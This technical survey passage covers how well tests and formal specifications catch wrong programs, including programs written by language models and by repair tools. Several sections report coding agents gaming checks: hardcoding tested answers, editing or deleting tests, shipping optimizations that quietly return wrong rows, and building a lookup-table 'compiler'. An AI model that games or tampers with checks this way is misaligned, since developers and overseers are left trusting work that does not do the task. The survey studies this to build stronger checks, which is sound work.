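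Programs from the same model failed together more often than programs from different models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if failures were independent. With five programs from a single model, the figure was only 24%.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the wrong programs and found that different failures often had the same cause. One problem required deciding from a grid's layout whether certain values are connected. On this problem, 34 programs produced 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most of them relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions. Counting distinct patterns would therefore exaggerate the variety of the errors.

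The variety in a single model's programs also depends on its settings. Disagreements between GPT-4o's programs revealed 54% of the tasks with errors in one benchmark when Valentin and colleagues ran the model at a low temperature, which makes its output less random, and 81% when they ran it at a high temperature.

Independently written programs can share errors, whether people or models write them. In 1986 Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers at two universities to write the same missile-defence program independently, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models worked as agents, able to use tools and correct their own code. They wrote 69 programs in three languages, and the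 48 that passed 200 random tests were then run on a million more. Two or more programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 such inputs expected by chance.

Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake, across companies and programming languages. The specification requires a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0,0), (4,0) and (2,1), the smallest circle has a radius of 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5. If the given radius is 2.2, the faulty programs wrongly output that the points don't fit. The faults that Knight and Leveson's programmers shared were also mostly in geometric calculations.

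This error is small and probably coupled to mutants. A correct program can treat wide triangles as a special case, using half the longest side as the radius, and a mutant that deletes this case makes the same mistake. To kill this mutant, a suite needs a test with a wide triangle and a radius between the correct value and the mutant's value, and that test would also reject the faulty programs. Random tests are much less effective. In each language, programs failed together on 419 of the million inputs, and a fault that appears this rarely has a 92% chance of surviving 200 random tests.

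### Weaker and stronger models

Models of different ability make different types of error, so findings about one model may not hold for the next. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) classified 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed. Seven models wrote the programs, and the table shows the C++ compilation errors for four of those models.

| Model | Compilation errors | Missing import | Mismatched types |
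|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2,486 | 54% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 571 | 93% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 347 | 57% | 14% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 102 | 1% | 29% |

Missing imports make up more than half of the errors for the first three models, but gpt-oss-120b made only one such error. The models had no compiler to check their work. Human programmers and today's coding agents usually have one, so these errors are probably even rarer in the code a current agent delivers.

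The same trend appears in programs that compile. For one problem that Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues examined, 254 programs were too slow because they counted step by step instead of using a direct formula. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and the strongest models wrote none. Ron and colleagues ran 48 programs on a million inputs, and 27 never failed, including every one from OpenAI's current Codex agent. Most of the failures were on rare inputs, and some came from a passage in the specification that can be read two ways.

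None of these studies covers the even stronger models released since then. If the trend continues, the errors that almost any test catches will disappear first, leaving misreadings and rare cases. A stronger model could then write far fewer wrong programs and still have a lower detection rate, because the remaining ones would be harder to catch.

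## Programs selected because they pass

In most of the studies of model-written code, a model attempted a task and the result was tested afterwards. Many systems instead select programs for passing the tests, by resampling or by training. Researchers call a program plausible if it passes the tests, whether or not it is correct. When programs are selected this way, a plausible program need not be an attempt at the task.

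The earliest large body of evidence comes from automated program repair, in which a tool edits a faulty program until every test passes.

### How GenProg searches

GenProg is the best-known of the early repair tools. It needs a faulty C program and a test suite in which at least one test fails. Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), describe its search, which goes roughly as follows:

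1. GenProg looks for suspicious statements, meaning those that the failing tests execute.
2. It creates a population of random patches. Each one deletes code at a suspicious place or copies in code from elsewhere in the same program.
3. It runs the tests on each patched program and computes a weighted count of the tests passed.
4. It picks patches at random, favouring those with high counts, then combines and mutates them to make the next generation.
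5. It stops when a patch passes every test or when time runs out.

GenProg, an automated program repair tool, takes any code it inserts from elsewhere in the same program. Its designers assumed that programs contain repeated logic, so logic that is wrong in one place is probably right in another. This assumption resembles the competent programmer hypothesis, except that the correct code is expected to be elsewhere in the program rather than a small edit away.

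The count in step 3 can seldom guide the search as intended, because most of the faulty programs in GenProg's main evaluation failed only one test. A patch either passes that test, which ends the search, or scores no higher than the unpatched program. RSRepair, a similar tool that searches at random, reportedly found patches faster.

### Patches that delete the feature

GenProg's developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in large C programs, including the PHP interpreter and the image library libtiff. Qi, Long and colleagues examined these patches, and those from two other tools, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). For each wrong patch that passed, they wrote a new test that exposed the error.

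| Tool | Patches examined | Passed the tests | Correct | Passed, but amounted to a single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

GenProg's five correct patches repaired only two of the 105 defects. Most of the other patches did not give the right output on the existing tests and passed only because the scripts that ran the tests were faulty. The last column includes patches that insert a "return" or "exit" so that the program skips some code.

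Deletion works so often because the failing test may be the only one that uses the faulty feature. Removing the feature makes that test pass and breaks nothing else that the suite covers. One patch of this kind left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. Another removed a faulty overflow check from libtiff, which brought back a security hole that could let an attacker run code.

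Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes statements, forces conditions to be true or false, and inserts "return" statements. Kali found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three. GenProg found passing patches for 18 defects and correct ones for two, and AE found passing patches for 27 and correct ones for three.

These wrong programs are often textually close to correct ones. A deletion changes the faulty program by one edit, so if the developer's repair was also small, the patched program is only a few edits from correct code. A patched program can therefore satisfy the competent programmer hypothesis even though no competent programmer would have deleted the feature.

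Mutation testing would have given a warning here. A deletion patch that passes the whole suite also passes every test that the faulty program already passed, so relative to those tests it is a surviving mutant of that program. A mutation tool that deletes statements would have reported it as a sign that none of those tests detects the feature's removal. Kali is similar to such a tool, but it presents the surviving mutant as a repair.

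### How rare correct patches are

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, studied two later tools, SPR and Prophet, which can also add conditions, replace values and adapt copied statements. Long and Rinard excluded 36 of the 105 defects because these were deliberate changes in functionality, not bugs. For each of the remaining 69, they examined 16 versions of the search space.

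For 45 defects, no version contained a correct patch. For another 15, each version contained at most one, and the most for any defect was four. If Φ is the set of programs that these tools can reach, the competent programmer hypothesis fails for about two thirds of the defects. Allowing more kinds of edit would make the hypothesis hold for more defects, but Φ would also contain more wrong programs that pass.

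In most of the programs, plausible patches (those that pass the tests) outnumbered correct ones by hundreds or even a thousand to one. In PHP, the ratio was typically only in the tens, and for three PHP defects every plausible patch was correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's test suite, which has about ten times as many tests as any of the others. A stronger suite is the obvious explanation, though the programs also differ in other ways.

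With 500 plausible patches for each correct one, a tool that picks among them at random is right 0.2% of the time. Prophet did better because it ranks patches by features learned from successful human repairs. Its basic search space contained correct patches for 19 defects, and the first patch to pass was correct for 15 of them. SPR, which uses hand-written ranking rules, achieved this for 11. In effect, Prophet partly restores the competent programmer hypothesis by preferring patches that a person might have written. The search space contained no correct patch for the other 50 defects, so any patch from it that passed was wrong.

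Enlarging the search space added correct patches for more defects, but the tools often found fewer correct patches. They had more candidates to test in the same time, and more wrong patches passed the tests before the search reached a correct one.

### What better tests changed

Qi and colleagues repaired the faulty scripts, added the tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again on the same defects. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced no patches. The stronger suite removed all the false passes but yielded no more correct patches, probably because GenProg could hardly produce any. SPR's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but only three of these patches were also in GenProg's search space.

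Better tests can improve the results of a repair tool that can sometimes find a correct patch. Smith and colleagues used 998 faulty versions of six small programs, written by students in an introductory course. Each program had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor from the requirements and one generated mostly by a tool from a correct solution. They repaired programs with one suite and judged the patches with the other. Suites with higher coverage led to better patches, and so did using the instructor's tests instead of the generated ones.

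Even so, many patches fitted the tests used for the repair and broke other behaviour. If a program already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break tests in the other suite as to fix them. The students also overfitted when they repaired their own programs, and the tools did no worse. The students never saw the instructor's tests, but they could submit as often as they liked and learned how many each version passed. This suggests that selection can affect human programmers too, although these were beginners writing programs of about 20 lines.

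### Coding agents and visible tests

Language models encode much more information than GenProg about what correct code looks like, so far more of their passing programs are correct. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. The agents could read, run and edit most of the tests, but up to ten per problem were hidden. Gabor and colleagues used language models to flag suspicious programs and reviewed these by hand.

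The table covers the 145 problems whose tests accepted every correct answer.

| Agent | Passed the visible tests | Genuine attempts | Fixed answers or unsound shortcuts | Changed the tests first | Deleted the tests after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 114 | 113 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 70 | 63 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 | 86 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

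Almost all of Codex's passing programs were genuine attempts, but one in ten of Claude Code's were not. Claude Code wrote another 26 programs with fixed answers or unsound shortcuts, but these failed the visible tests. Gabor and colleagues think Gemini deleted the tests because it had learned in training to clean up its own test files.

One of Claude Code's programs tried every possibility when n was at most 3 and printed 0 for anything larger. Claude Code explained in a comment that most tests with a large n probably had the answer 0. No small edit would make this program correct, because it has no algorithm for large inputs. Mutants of a correct solution would probably not have revealed the gap in the tests. A mutant that always returns 0 fails the small cases, and ordinary mutation operators don't produce one that returns 0 only for large inputs.

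Hidden tests don't reliably catch such programs. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts also passed the hidden tests, which came from the same poorly chosen collection as the visible tests.

For the other nine problems, the tests rejected some correct answers. One problem called for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for the input 1 the test accepted only the pair 20250126 and 1. Codex wrote fixed answers into four of its nine programs for these problems, Claude Code into three and Gemini into two, which suggests that overly strict tests can also lead to incorrect programs.

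### Tests that no correct program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, every task is like this by design. *ImpossibleBench* used a language model to alter the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradict the task description, which means any program that passes must violate the description. In the "one-off" version, one expected result is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results for the same input. The agents could edit the tests, but the instructions told them not to, and to stop and report any faulty test.

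GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of bug fixes in real Python projects, and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench. These figures measure how often a model will break the rules when there is no other way to pass, not how many passing programs are wrong on ordinary tasks, where a correct solution also passes.

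The rates also depend heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from as high as 92% under looser prompts to 1% when the prompt told it to stop at a faulty test. o3, another OpenAI model, still had a rate of 33% under the strictest prompt.

A tiny example shows what mutation testing makes of such a program. Suppose the task is to double a number, but one test expects 5 for the input 2. This program passes:

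```
if x = 2, return 5
else return 2 × x
```

Deleting the special case makes the program correct, so the competent programmer hypothesis holds. But the mutant without the special case fails the faulty test, so a mutation tool counts it as killed and raises the test suite's mutation score for rejecting the correct program.

### Faster programs that do less

GSO is a benchmark of difficult but achievable software optimization tasks. An agent receives a working project and must make part of it faster without changing its results. In a post on the benchmark, Shetty and Jain (2025) report that on average 30% of a model's solutions gamed the task. Some of these failed the correctness tests, but 18% of all attempts were exploits that passed, and for o3 the figure was as high as 30%. GPT-5 labelled the exploits by majority vote, using criteria that the researchers had refined by checking hundreds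 of cases by hand.

In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to speed up the selection of rows in a data library. If the requested row numbers form an unbroken sequence, such as 3, 4, 5, 6, the library can copy the rows as one block. Instead of checking the whole sequence, Claude's code checked only the first, middle and last numbers. The sequence 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 passes this check, so the library returns row 3 where the user asked for row 7. The tests used unbroken, reversed and random sequences, and none exposed the error.

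This program is close to a correct one because the agent started from code that was correct but slow. Mutation testing would have given a partial warning. A mutant that skips the comparison of the middle number almost certainly survives, because the first and last numbers already determine the result in tests like these. A developer might kill it by adding the sequence 0, 1, 7, 3, 4, but the delivered program handles that sequence correctly. Only a test with the wrong number in some other position reveals the error.

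### Larger programs

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 larger tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests exercise each feature separately, while the hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, for example, the visible tests cover joining tables and grouping rows, and a hidden test does both in one query. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

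gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly all agents passed close to 100% of the visible tests, but their pass rates on the hidden tests varied widely. Large gaps between the two rates were more common on large tasks. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps.

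Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call this difference the reward hacking gap, after the term for exploiting a reward without doing what its designer wanted. Combining features is harder than implementing them one by one, so an unfinished program by a well-meaning programmer would also show a gap. When they inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits, fewer than the name suggests. Most failures came from features that didn't work together or from missed edge cases. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code could not find columns from a joined table.

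Mutating that database would not reveal the problem, because the code that should connect joining and grouping is missing. Mutating the reference program would probably work better, because a mutant that breaks only that connection should survive the visible tests, which never use the two features together. But a developer who already had a correct reference program would have less need for the agent's version.

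The clearest deliberate exploit was a C compiler written by an agent using Codex. The agent ran the public test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each test program and reproduced the stored output. It passed 97% of the public tests and none of the hidden ones. This is a larger version of the table of squares, and mutating its entries would again give a high mutation score.

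Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. More searching did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the largest gaps grew.

Training models to produce passing programs can have a similar effect. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Task difficulty also matters. When the evaluator METR reviewed successful runs on tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. Newer models often exploit a given benchmark less than older ones, but people also give them harder tasks.

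### Weak checks and tampering

A wrong program can pass because the check is weak or because of tampering. A weak check runs as intended but still accepts the program. Tampering interferes with the check so that its result no longer means anything. GenProg's patches include examples of both, although GenProg had no concept of cheating.

For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program had ended without reporting an error. GenProg accepted 155 patches, of which 137 gave wrong output on the tests. For PHP, the patched interpreter ran the script that judged each patch, so a patch could count as a success by making that script crash or end early. Only 29 of the 196 accepted PHP patches really passed.

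| How the wrong program passed | Kind | Would surviving mutants reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The test ignores the output | weak check | yes, mutants with wrong output survive |
| The program stores the tested answers | weak check | seldom |
| The program breaks the script that judges it | tampering | sometimes, if mutants break it too |
| The returned value claims to equal any expected result | tampering | no |
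| The agent edits the tests | tampering | no, if the tool uses the original tests |

Ordinary mutants don't rewrite test files, so even a perfect mutation score provides no evidence about whether an agent could rewrite them. Running a mutation tool on the edited tests might reveal crude tampering, because tests that accept everything would kill no mutants. But an agent that changed only one expected result would barely affect the score.

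The models in *ImpossibleBench* differed mainly in which of these methods they used. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, more than 79% of the false passes by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder came from editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including special cases for tested inputs. Making the tests read-only therefore worked much better against the false passes of Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests, than it could against special cases. Hiding the tests brought the rate of false passes close to zero, but it also led the models to solve fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

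Developers can guard against tampering by protecting the check, for example by keeping separate copies of the tests that the agent cannot reach, but fixing a weak check requires better tests or a better specification. They can't tell which remedy to use from a single "exploitation rate" that combines the two problems.

### Mutation scores and false passes

No study appears to have tested whether language models exploit test suites less often when the suites have high mutation scores. The closest evidence comes from program repair. One large experiment ran the repair tool GenProg on 142 faulty versions of ten C programs, using 14,600 randomly drawn test suites. GenProg produced 3,818 repairs, and 40% of them broke something that had worked before.

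Repairs guided by suites with higher mutation scores broke things less often. The correlation averaged −0.64 across the eight programs where it could be calculated. However, the number of tests correlated about as strongly, at −0.66, and the share of statements that the tests ran correlated more strongly, at −0.84. For one program, repairs were worse when the mutation score was higher. One likely reason is that mutants are spread over the whole file, while a repair tool changes only suspicious statements, so killing a mutant elsewhere does nothing to stop a bad repair.

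These correlations also look stronger than they are. Each data point combined all the suites up to a given score, so neighbouring points shared most of their data. For the four largest programs, the mutation scores came from only 1% to 3% of the mutants. The experiment supports using better tests to guide a repair tool, but not using the mutation score to predict how often the tool's repairs will be wrong.

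In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues gave the agents additional visible tests that combine features, as the hidden tests do, with mixed results. The gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 for the database, grew by 25 points for the C compiler, and hardly changed for several other tasks. They conclude that such tests help when the agent can do the task but lacks the signal, and can backfire when the task is too hard.

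Deliberate attacks on a check can produce more targeted improvements. On KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, one agent searched for exploits while another repaired the check. This lowered the success rate of publicly reported exploits from 62% to 0%. On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the same approach lowered the success rate of attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro only from 39% to 17%.

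### Programs that verify

A formal proof rules out some of these shortcuts. A program that only stores the answers to the tests fails verification if the specification determines the result for every input. But if the specification allows other results, a search can still find a program that satisfies it without doing what was intended. This risk is greater if a model also writes the specification, because a weak postcondition is usually easier to prove than a strong one.

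Models may choose a weak specification because it is easier to prove, but there is much less evidence about this than about tests, and no study seems to have counted how often it happens. The Dafny programs without postconditions that Vempaty and colleagues studied show that a proof can guarantee very little, but they don't show that the model was looking for an easy way to pass.

Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, guarded against both weak specifications and tampering. They removed the specifications, loop invariants and other proof steps from 110 Dafny programs and had language models write them again. If verification failed, the model tried again using the error messages. A combination of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 succeeded on 98.2% of the programs within eight rounds of repair.

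To stop a model from succeeding with a weak specification, they kept test cases next to each program. Dafny checks these by proof, using only the method's precondition and postcondition and ignoring its code. One method searches a sorted array for x and returns its position, or −1 if x is absent. A model might write this postcondition:

if 0 ≤ result < length of the array, then the element at that position is x.

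The code satisfies the postcondition, but a test that searches [1, 4, 4, 6] for 1 and expects position 0 fails. Dafny cannot use the postcondition alone to rule out −1, or even 17, which isn't a position in the array. The test exposes the weak specification even though the code is correct. Such tests protect against weak specifications only in the cases they cover, because a postcondition could list those cases one by one, just as a program can.

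Faria and colleagues also had to stop the models from changing what Dafny checks. Their rules forbid adding assumptions without proof, removing the tests, and switching off the check that the program terminates. Without the termination check, Dafny can accept a method that runs forever, because a postcondition only restricts results and such a method never returns one. A mutation score for the original specification would not reveal any of these changes.

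The weak postcondition also shows how much the score depends on which program a tool mutates. In the correct search method, a mutant that returns −1 after finding x still verifies, which reveals the missing requirement. Now suppose an optimizer has replaced the whole method with "return −1", which also verifies. Changing −1 to 0 or 1 makes verification fail, because the element at that position may not be x. The same weak specification therefore kills both mutants and gets a perfect score, even though the program is useless. A vacuity check would catch this program, but it would miss one that finds x for even a single input.

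## Better fault models, and measures without one

Standard mutation operators imitate slips in a program's text, so they poorly represent the errors of a source that misreads tasks or searches for ways to pass. One remedy is to keep the mutation score but replace the mutants with wrong programs more like those the source produces. The other is to stop sampling wrong programs and check whether the specification would accept any.

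### Programs that skip the task

The simplest new mutation operator replaces a method's whole body with a default result, such as 0 or an empty list. Silva and colleagues added it to MutDafny because the tool's other operators make only local changes. It exposed a weak specification for a method that should compute how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. The only postcondition is that the result is not negative, so a body that returns 0 verifies, even though a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1 needs 462 more.

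This mutant represents a producer that does no work. It takes one verification run per method, and it would also expose the weakness of the earlier sorting specification that requires only ascending order. But the choice of constant matters, because the weak search specification accepts a method that always returns −1 and rejects one that always returns 0.

A memorized-answer mutant copies the expected results from the tests and returns a default value for every other input. For the common-elements method, it might return [4,5] for the arrays [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10] and the empty list for all other inputs. It represents a program selected only for passing its tests. It survives the tests it was copied from however good they are, so including it in their mutation score adds no information. It is useful for evaluating a different check, such as hidden tests or a specification. The original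 common-elements specification accepts it, but the repaired one, with "if and only if", rejects it.

### Mutants written by language models

A language model can also write the mutants. *LLMorpheus* (Tip, Bell and Schäfer, 2025) replaces one piece of a JavaScript program at a time, such as a condition or a function call's argument, with a placeholder and asks a model for three faulty ways to fill it. This produces mistakes that fixed operators seldom make, such as calling the wrong function. One real bug in the paper's examples was a missing call to the absolute-value function. A rule for deleting every such call would produce far too many mutants, whereas a model tends to suggest functions that a programmer might have confused.

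Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, compared such methods with older tools on 851 real Java bugs. They mutated the fixed version of each program and counted a bug as detected if tests that reveal it also killed at least one mutant. Their own prompt, LLMut, shows the model six real bugs from another collection and asks for about one mutant per line.

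| Method | Mutants | Bugs detected | Mutants that compile | Seconds per mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT, fixed rules | 340,728 | 40.1% | 100% | 0.02 |
| Major, fixed rules | 20,831 | 66.9% | 97% | 0.08 |
| LLMorpheus with DeepSeek-V3 | 21,356 | 69.3% | 68.1% | 5.44 |
| LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 | 33,596 | 91.1% | 77.6% | 2.57 |
| LLMut with StarChat | 28,058 | 38.5% | 16.4% | 7.53 |

Results depend heavily on both the prompt and the model. LLMut detected far more bugs than LLMorpheus when both used the same model, but it did worse than either rule-based tool when it used the small model StarChat. The models may have seen many of the bugs in training, because 605 come from Defects4J, a collection that has long been public. Wang and colleagues added 246 newer bugs to guard against this, but DeepSeek-V3 came out after those too.

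As in the earlier studies of coupling, the measure doesn't show that a developer who kills the mutants will reveal the bug.

These mutants are a model's learned imitations of human bugs. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that, for each piece of code, retrieves similar cases from 130,000 real bugs and shows them to a model trained on mutants that had been coupled with real bugs. It detected 92.6% of 1,991 Java bugs, compared with 57.9% for LLMut, mostly using models small enough to run cheaply. This is a clear improvement for judging tests of human code, but it is weaker evidence about code that models write, because a model asked to plant a bug may not make the mistakes it makes when trying to write correct code.

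### Changing the intent instead of the code

Someone who misreads a task may write a program that differs from the correct one everywhere. *Intent-Based Mutation Testing* (Hamidi, Khanfir and Papadakis) imitates this by changing the task description. A small language model replaces one word at a time with another that fits the context, and GPT-3.5 writes a program for each altered description. One task was to sort the values at even positions in a list and leave the others alone. Changing one "even" to "odd" produced a program that sorts the values at odd positions instead.

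They tried this on 29 short Java tasks and compared the results with µBERT, a tool that replaces single tokens of code with a small model's guesses. The intent-based mutants differed from the original program by about 69 tokens on average, compared with 1.3 for µBERT's. One mutant subsumes another if every test that kills the first also kills the second. 55% of the intent-based mutants were not subsumed by any µBERT mutant, so killing all the µBERT mutants would not guarantee killing these.

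Intent-based and µBERT mutants seem to complement each other. Hamidi and colleagues pooled the mutants from all their methods and removed the subsumed ones. Tests chosen to kill the intent-based mutants killed 82% of the rest, and tests chosen to kill the µBERT mutants killed 77%.

Many real methods have no written description to alter. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (Hamidi, Richter and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a model describe the code and then write a new program from that description. Details lost in the process become faults in the new program. In the paper's example, a function adds a space at the start of a comment unless the comment begins with certain punctuation marks. The description left out which marks, so the new program checked for different ones.

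They tested the technique on 40 faulty Python methods and, unlike most such studies, mutated the faulty version, which is the only one a developer would have. They then picked tests one at a time to kill the surviving mutants. With four tests, those chosen using round-trip mutants detected about 4.3 times as many faults as those chosen using traditional mutants, and with 30 tests about 1.7 times as many. But detection with round-trip mutants levelled off at about 45% of the faults, while traditional mutants eventually reached about 75%. Each Python method had only ten round-trip mutants, and a few tests killed them all.

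Deliberately altering the description before the second translation produced worse mutants than accidental misunderstandings did, although 40 methods is a small sample. One likely reason is that the alterations produced more programs that crashed, which almost any test would catch.

### Mutants written to evade the tests

All of these mutants are generated without using the tests. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) instead showed a model the task, a correct solution and the tests, and asked it for a subtly wrong program that passes every test. The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of small Python tasks that originally had about eight and three tests per task, respectively. They then used a much larger set of tests to determine whether the programs that passed were really wrong.

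The table shows how many mutants passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one mutant per task, and mutmut, a rule-based tool, made an average of 9 to 18 per task.

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the tests | 144 of 164 (88%) | 299 of 378 (79%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without the tests | 20 of 164 (12%) | 87 of 378 (23%) |
| mutmut | 126 of 2,841 (4%) | 195 of 3,427 (6%) |

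The comparison with mutmut is less lopsided in counts than in percentages, since mutmut found 126 such faults on HumanEval and the model 144. The difference between the first two rows is harder to explain away, because the model and the tasks were the same. Including the tests in the prompt isn't enough, however. Kiele and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues' study of 851 bugs had also tried a prompt with the tests, which did slightly worse than the one without. That prompt didn't ask the model to get past the tests.

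When the model could see why an attempt had failed and try up to twice more, it found a wrong program that passed the original tests on 163 of the 164 HumanEval tasks. Yet these tests do well on the usual measure, with a pooled mutation score of 92%. They killed 1,473 of the 1,599 mutmut mutants that ran and that either set of tests could kill.

These mutants represent some, but not all, producers that know the check and search for a way past it. The prompt forbade complete rewrites and arbitrary special numbers, which excluded most tables of memorized answers. The model also started from correct code, so its mutants stayed close to a correct program.

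The larger test set had gaps too. Of Gemini's first attempts, 65 passed both sets of tests. One of the researchers read all 65 and judged that 49 contained real bugs, nine were equivalent to the original, and seven depended on an ambiguity in the task. For instance, one task asks how often one string occurs in another, and no test uses an empty string.

A developer could add tests for the 49 bugs and let the model see the new suite, but a stronger model might then find other bugs. No finite suite ends this process when there are infinitely many possible inputs, because a program can always pass by storing the tested answers. A developer can still measure how many attempts a particular attacker needs. Gemini averaged about 1.2 per task, and a better suite should raise that number.

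### Wrong programs from the source itself

The most direct fault model is the source of the programs that the check will test. If a trusted reference can identify the wrong programs from that source, the share of them that the check rejects estimates the detection rate d.

Hamidi and colleagues similarly asked GPT-3.5 for ten programs per task, using the unaltered descriptions. The wrong programs produced 73 distinct patterns of failed tests. Their figures imply that only 24 of these patterns, about a third, also occurred among the µBERT mutants, which is weak coupling by a strict standard. But they had kept only tasks on which every method produced at least five wrong programs, so the tasks were difficult for GPT-3.5.

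Sampling from the source also has a statistical limit. If a check rejects all of N independently drawn wrong programs, we can be 95% confident that its true false-pass rate is below about 3/N. With 300 wrong programs, that bound is about 1%. But at a rate of 1%, a source that makes 300 wrong attempts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one past the check.

To keep the chance of any false pass in n wrong attempts below 5%, the false-pass rate must be below about 0.05/n. To show this by sampling, a researcher must test about 60n wrong programs and find that none pass, which means 18,000 programs for a search of 300 attempts. The result applies only to the source as it was when the researcher drew the sample, because further training can change its errors.

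### Does the specification fix the result?

The second remedy does without wrong programs. Let P(x) mean that the precondition allows the input x, and let Q(x, y) mean that the postcondition accepts y as the result for x. The specification fixes the result if, for every x and all possible results y₁ and y₂:

if P(x), Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂), then y₁ = y₂.

A solver searches for a counterexample, which is a permitted input for which the specification accepts two different results. If it proves that none exists, all programs that meet the specification return the same result for each permitted input. Because the proof does not rely on a sample of programs, this holds no matter who or what wrote the program, how many attempts it took, or how strong an optimizer was used.

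For the original common-elements specification, a solver can find two different results, [] and [2,3], that both satisfy the specification for the input arrays [1,2,3] and [2,3,4]. The specification therefore doesn't determine the result, and the counterexample points to the missing guarantee.

The repaired specification excludes [], but [2,3] and [3,2] still both pass, so the check fails again. If the order doesn't matter, the developer can replace y₁ = y₂ with the looser requirement that both results contain each element the same number of times. The proof then succeeds, because any element of y₁ is in both input arrays and hence in y₂, the same holds in reverse, and neither result contains repetitions.

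The comparison must not be too loose. If the developer only required y₁ and y₂ to have the same elements, ignoring how often each occurs, the check would succeed even without the postcondition that forbids repetitions, although the specification would then accept [2,2,3]. The developer has to choose the comparison, because a solver can't determine which differences between results matter.

### Running the check in practice

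In Dafny, Silva and colleagues run this check by calling the method twice on equal inputs. An earlier version of the check, from *VeriEquivBench* (2025), called the method once and compared its result with an arbitrary value that satisfied the postcondition. Silva and colleagues report that it failed on a strong specification for squaring the elements of an array, because Dafny could no longer establish that the arbitrary array had existed before the call.

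A failed proof does not show that a specification is weak. One method in Silva and colleagues' collection adds up neighbouring numbers in a list. Its specification fixes the length and every element of the result, but Dafny didn't prove that two lists satisfying it are equal until someone added a few lines of proof. Silva and colleagues therefore also require a second verified program with a different result before they call a specification weak.

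They look for that second program by mutation. The mutants no longer represent a population of errors, so they don't need to resemble real mistakes. One surviving mutant with a different result is enough to show that the specification is weak. This also allows a much smaller search. On a sample of 491 methods, Silva and colleagues chose the set of operators that needed the least computation while still exposing every weakness the full set had exposed. It generated 22.7% of the mutants, and on other methods it exposed 91.6% of 2,841 weak specifications.

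Of the 3,910 methods, 587 had strong specifications and 3,323 had weak ones. The tool classified 91% of the methods automatically. Among the single-method files in the VeriEquivBench collection, 70% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. Some of these may allow more than one result on purpose, but the ladder specification was also labelled strong.

*SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-call check while a language model is still writing specifications for C programs. If the verifier can't prove the results equal, the model receives the failed proof and any counterexample and tries to strengthen the postcondition. Its check compares only returned values, so it ignores anything a C function writes to memory, whereas Silva and colleagues also compare the memory that a method may change.

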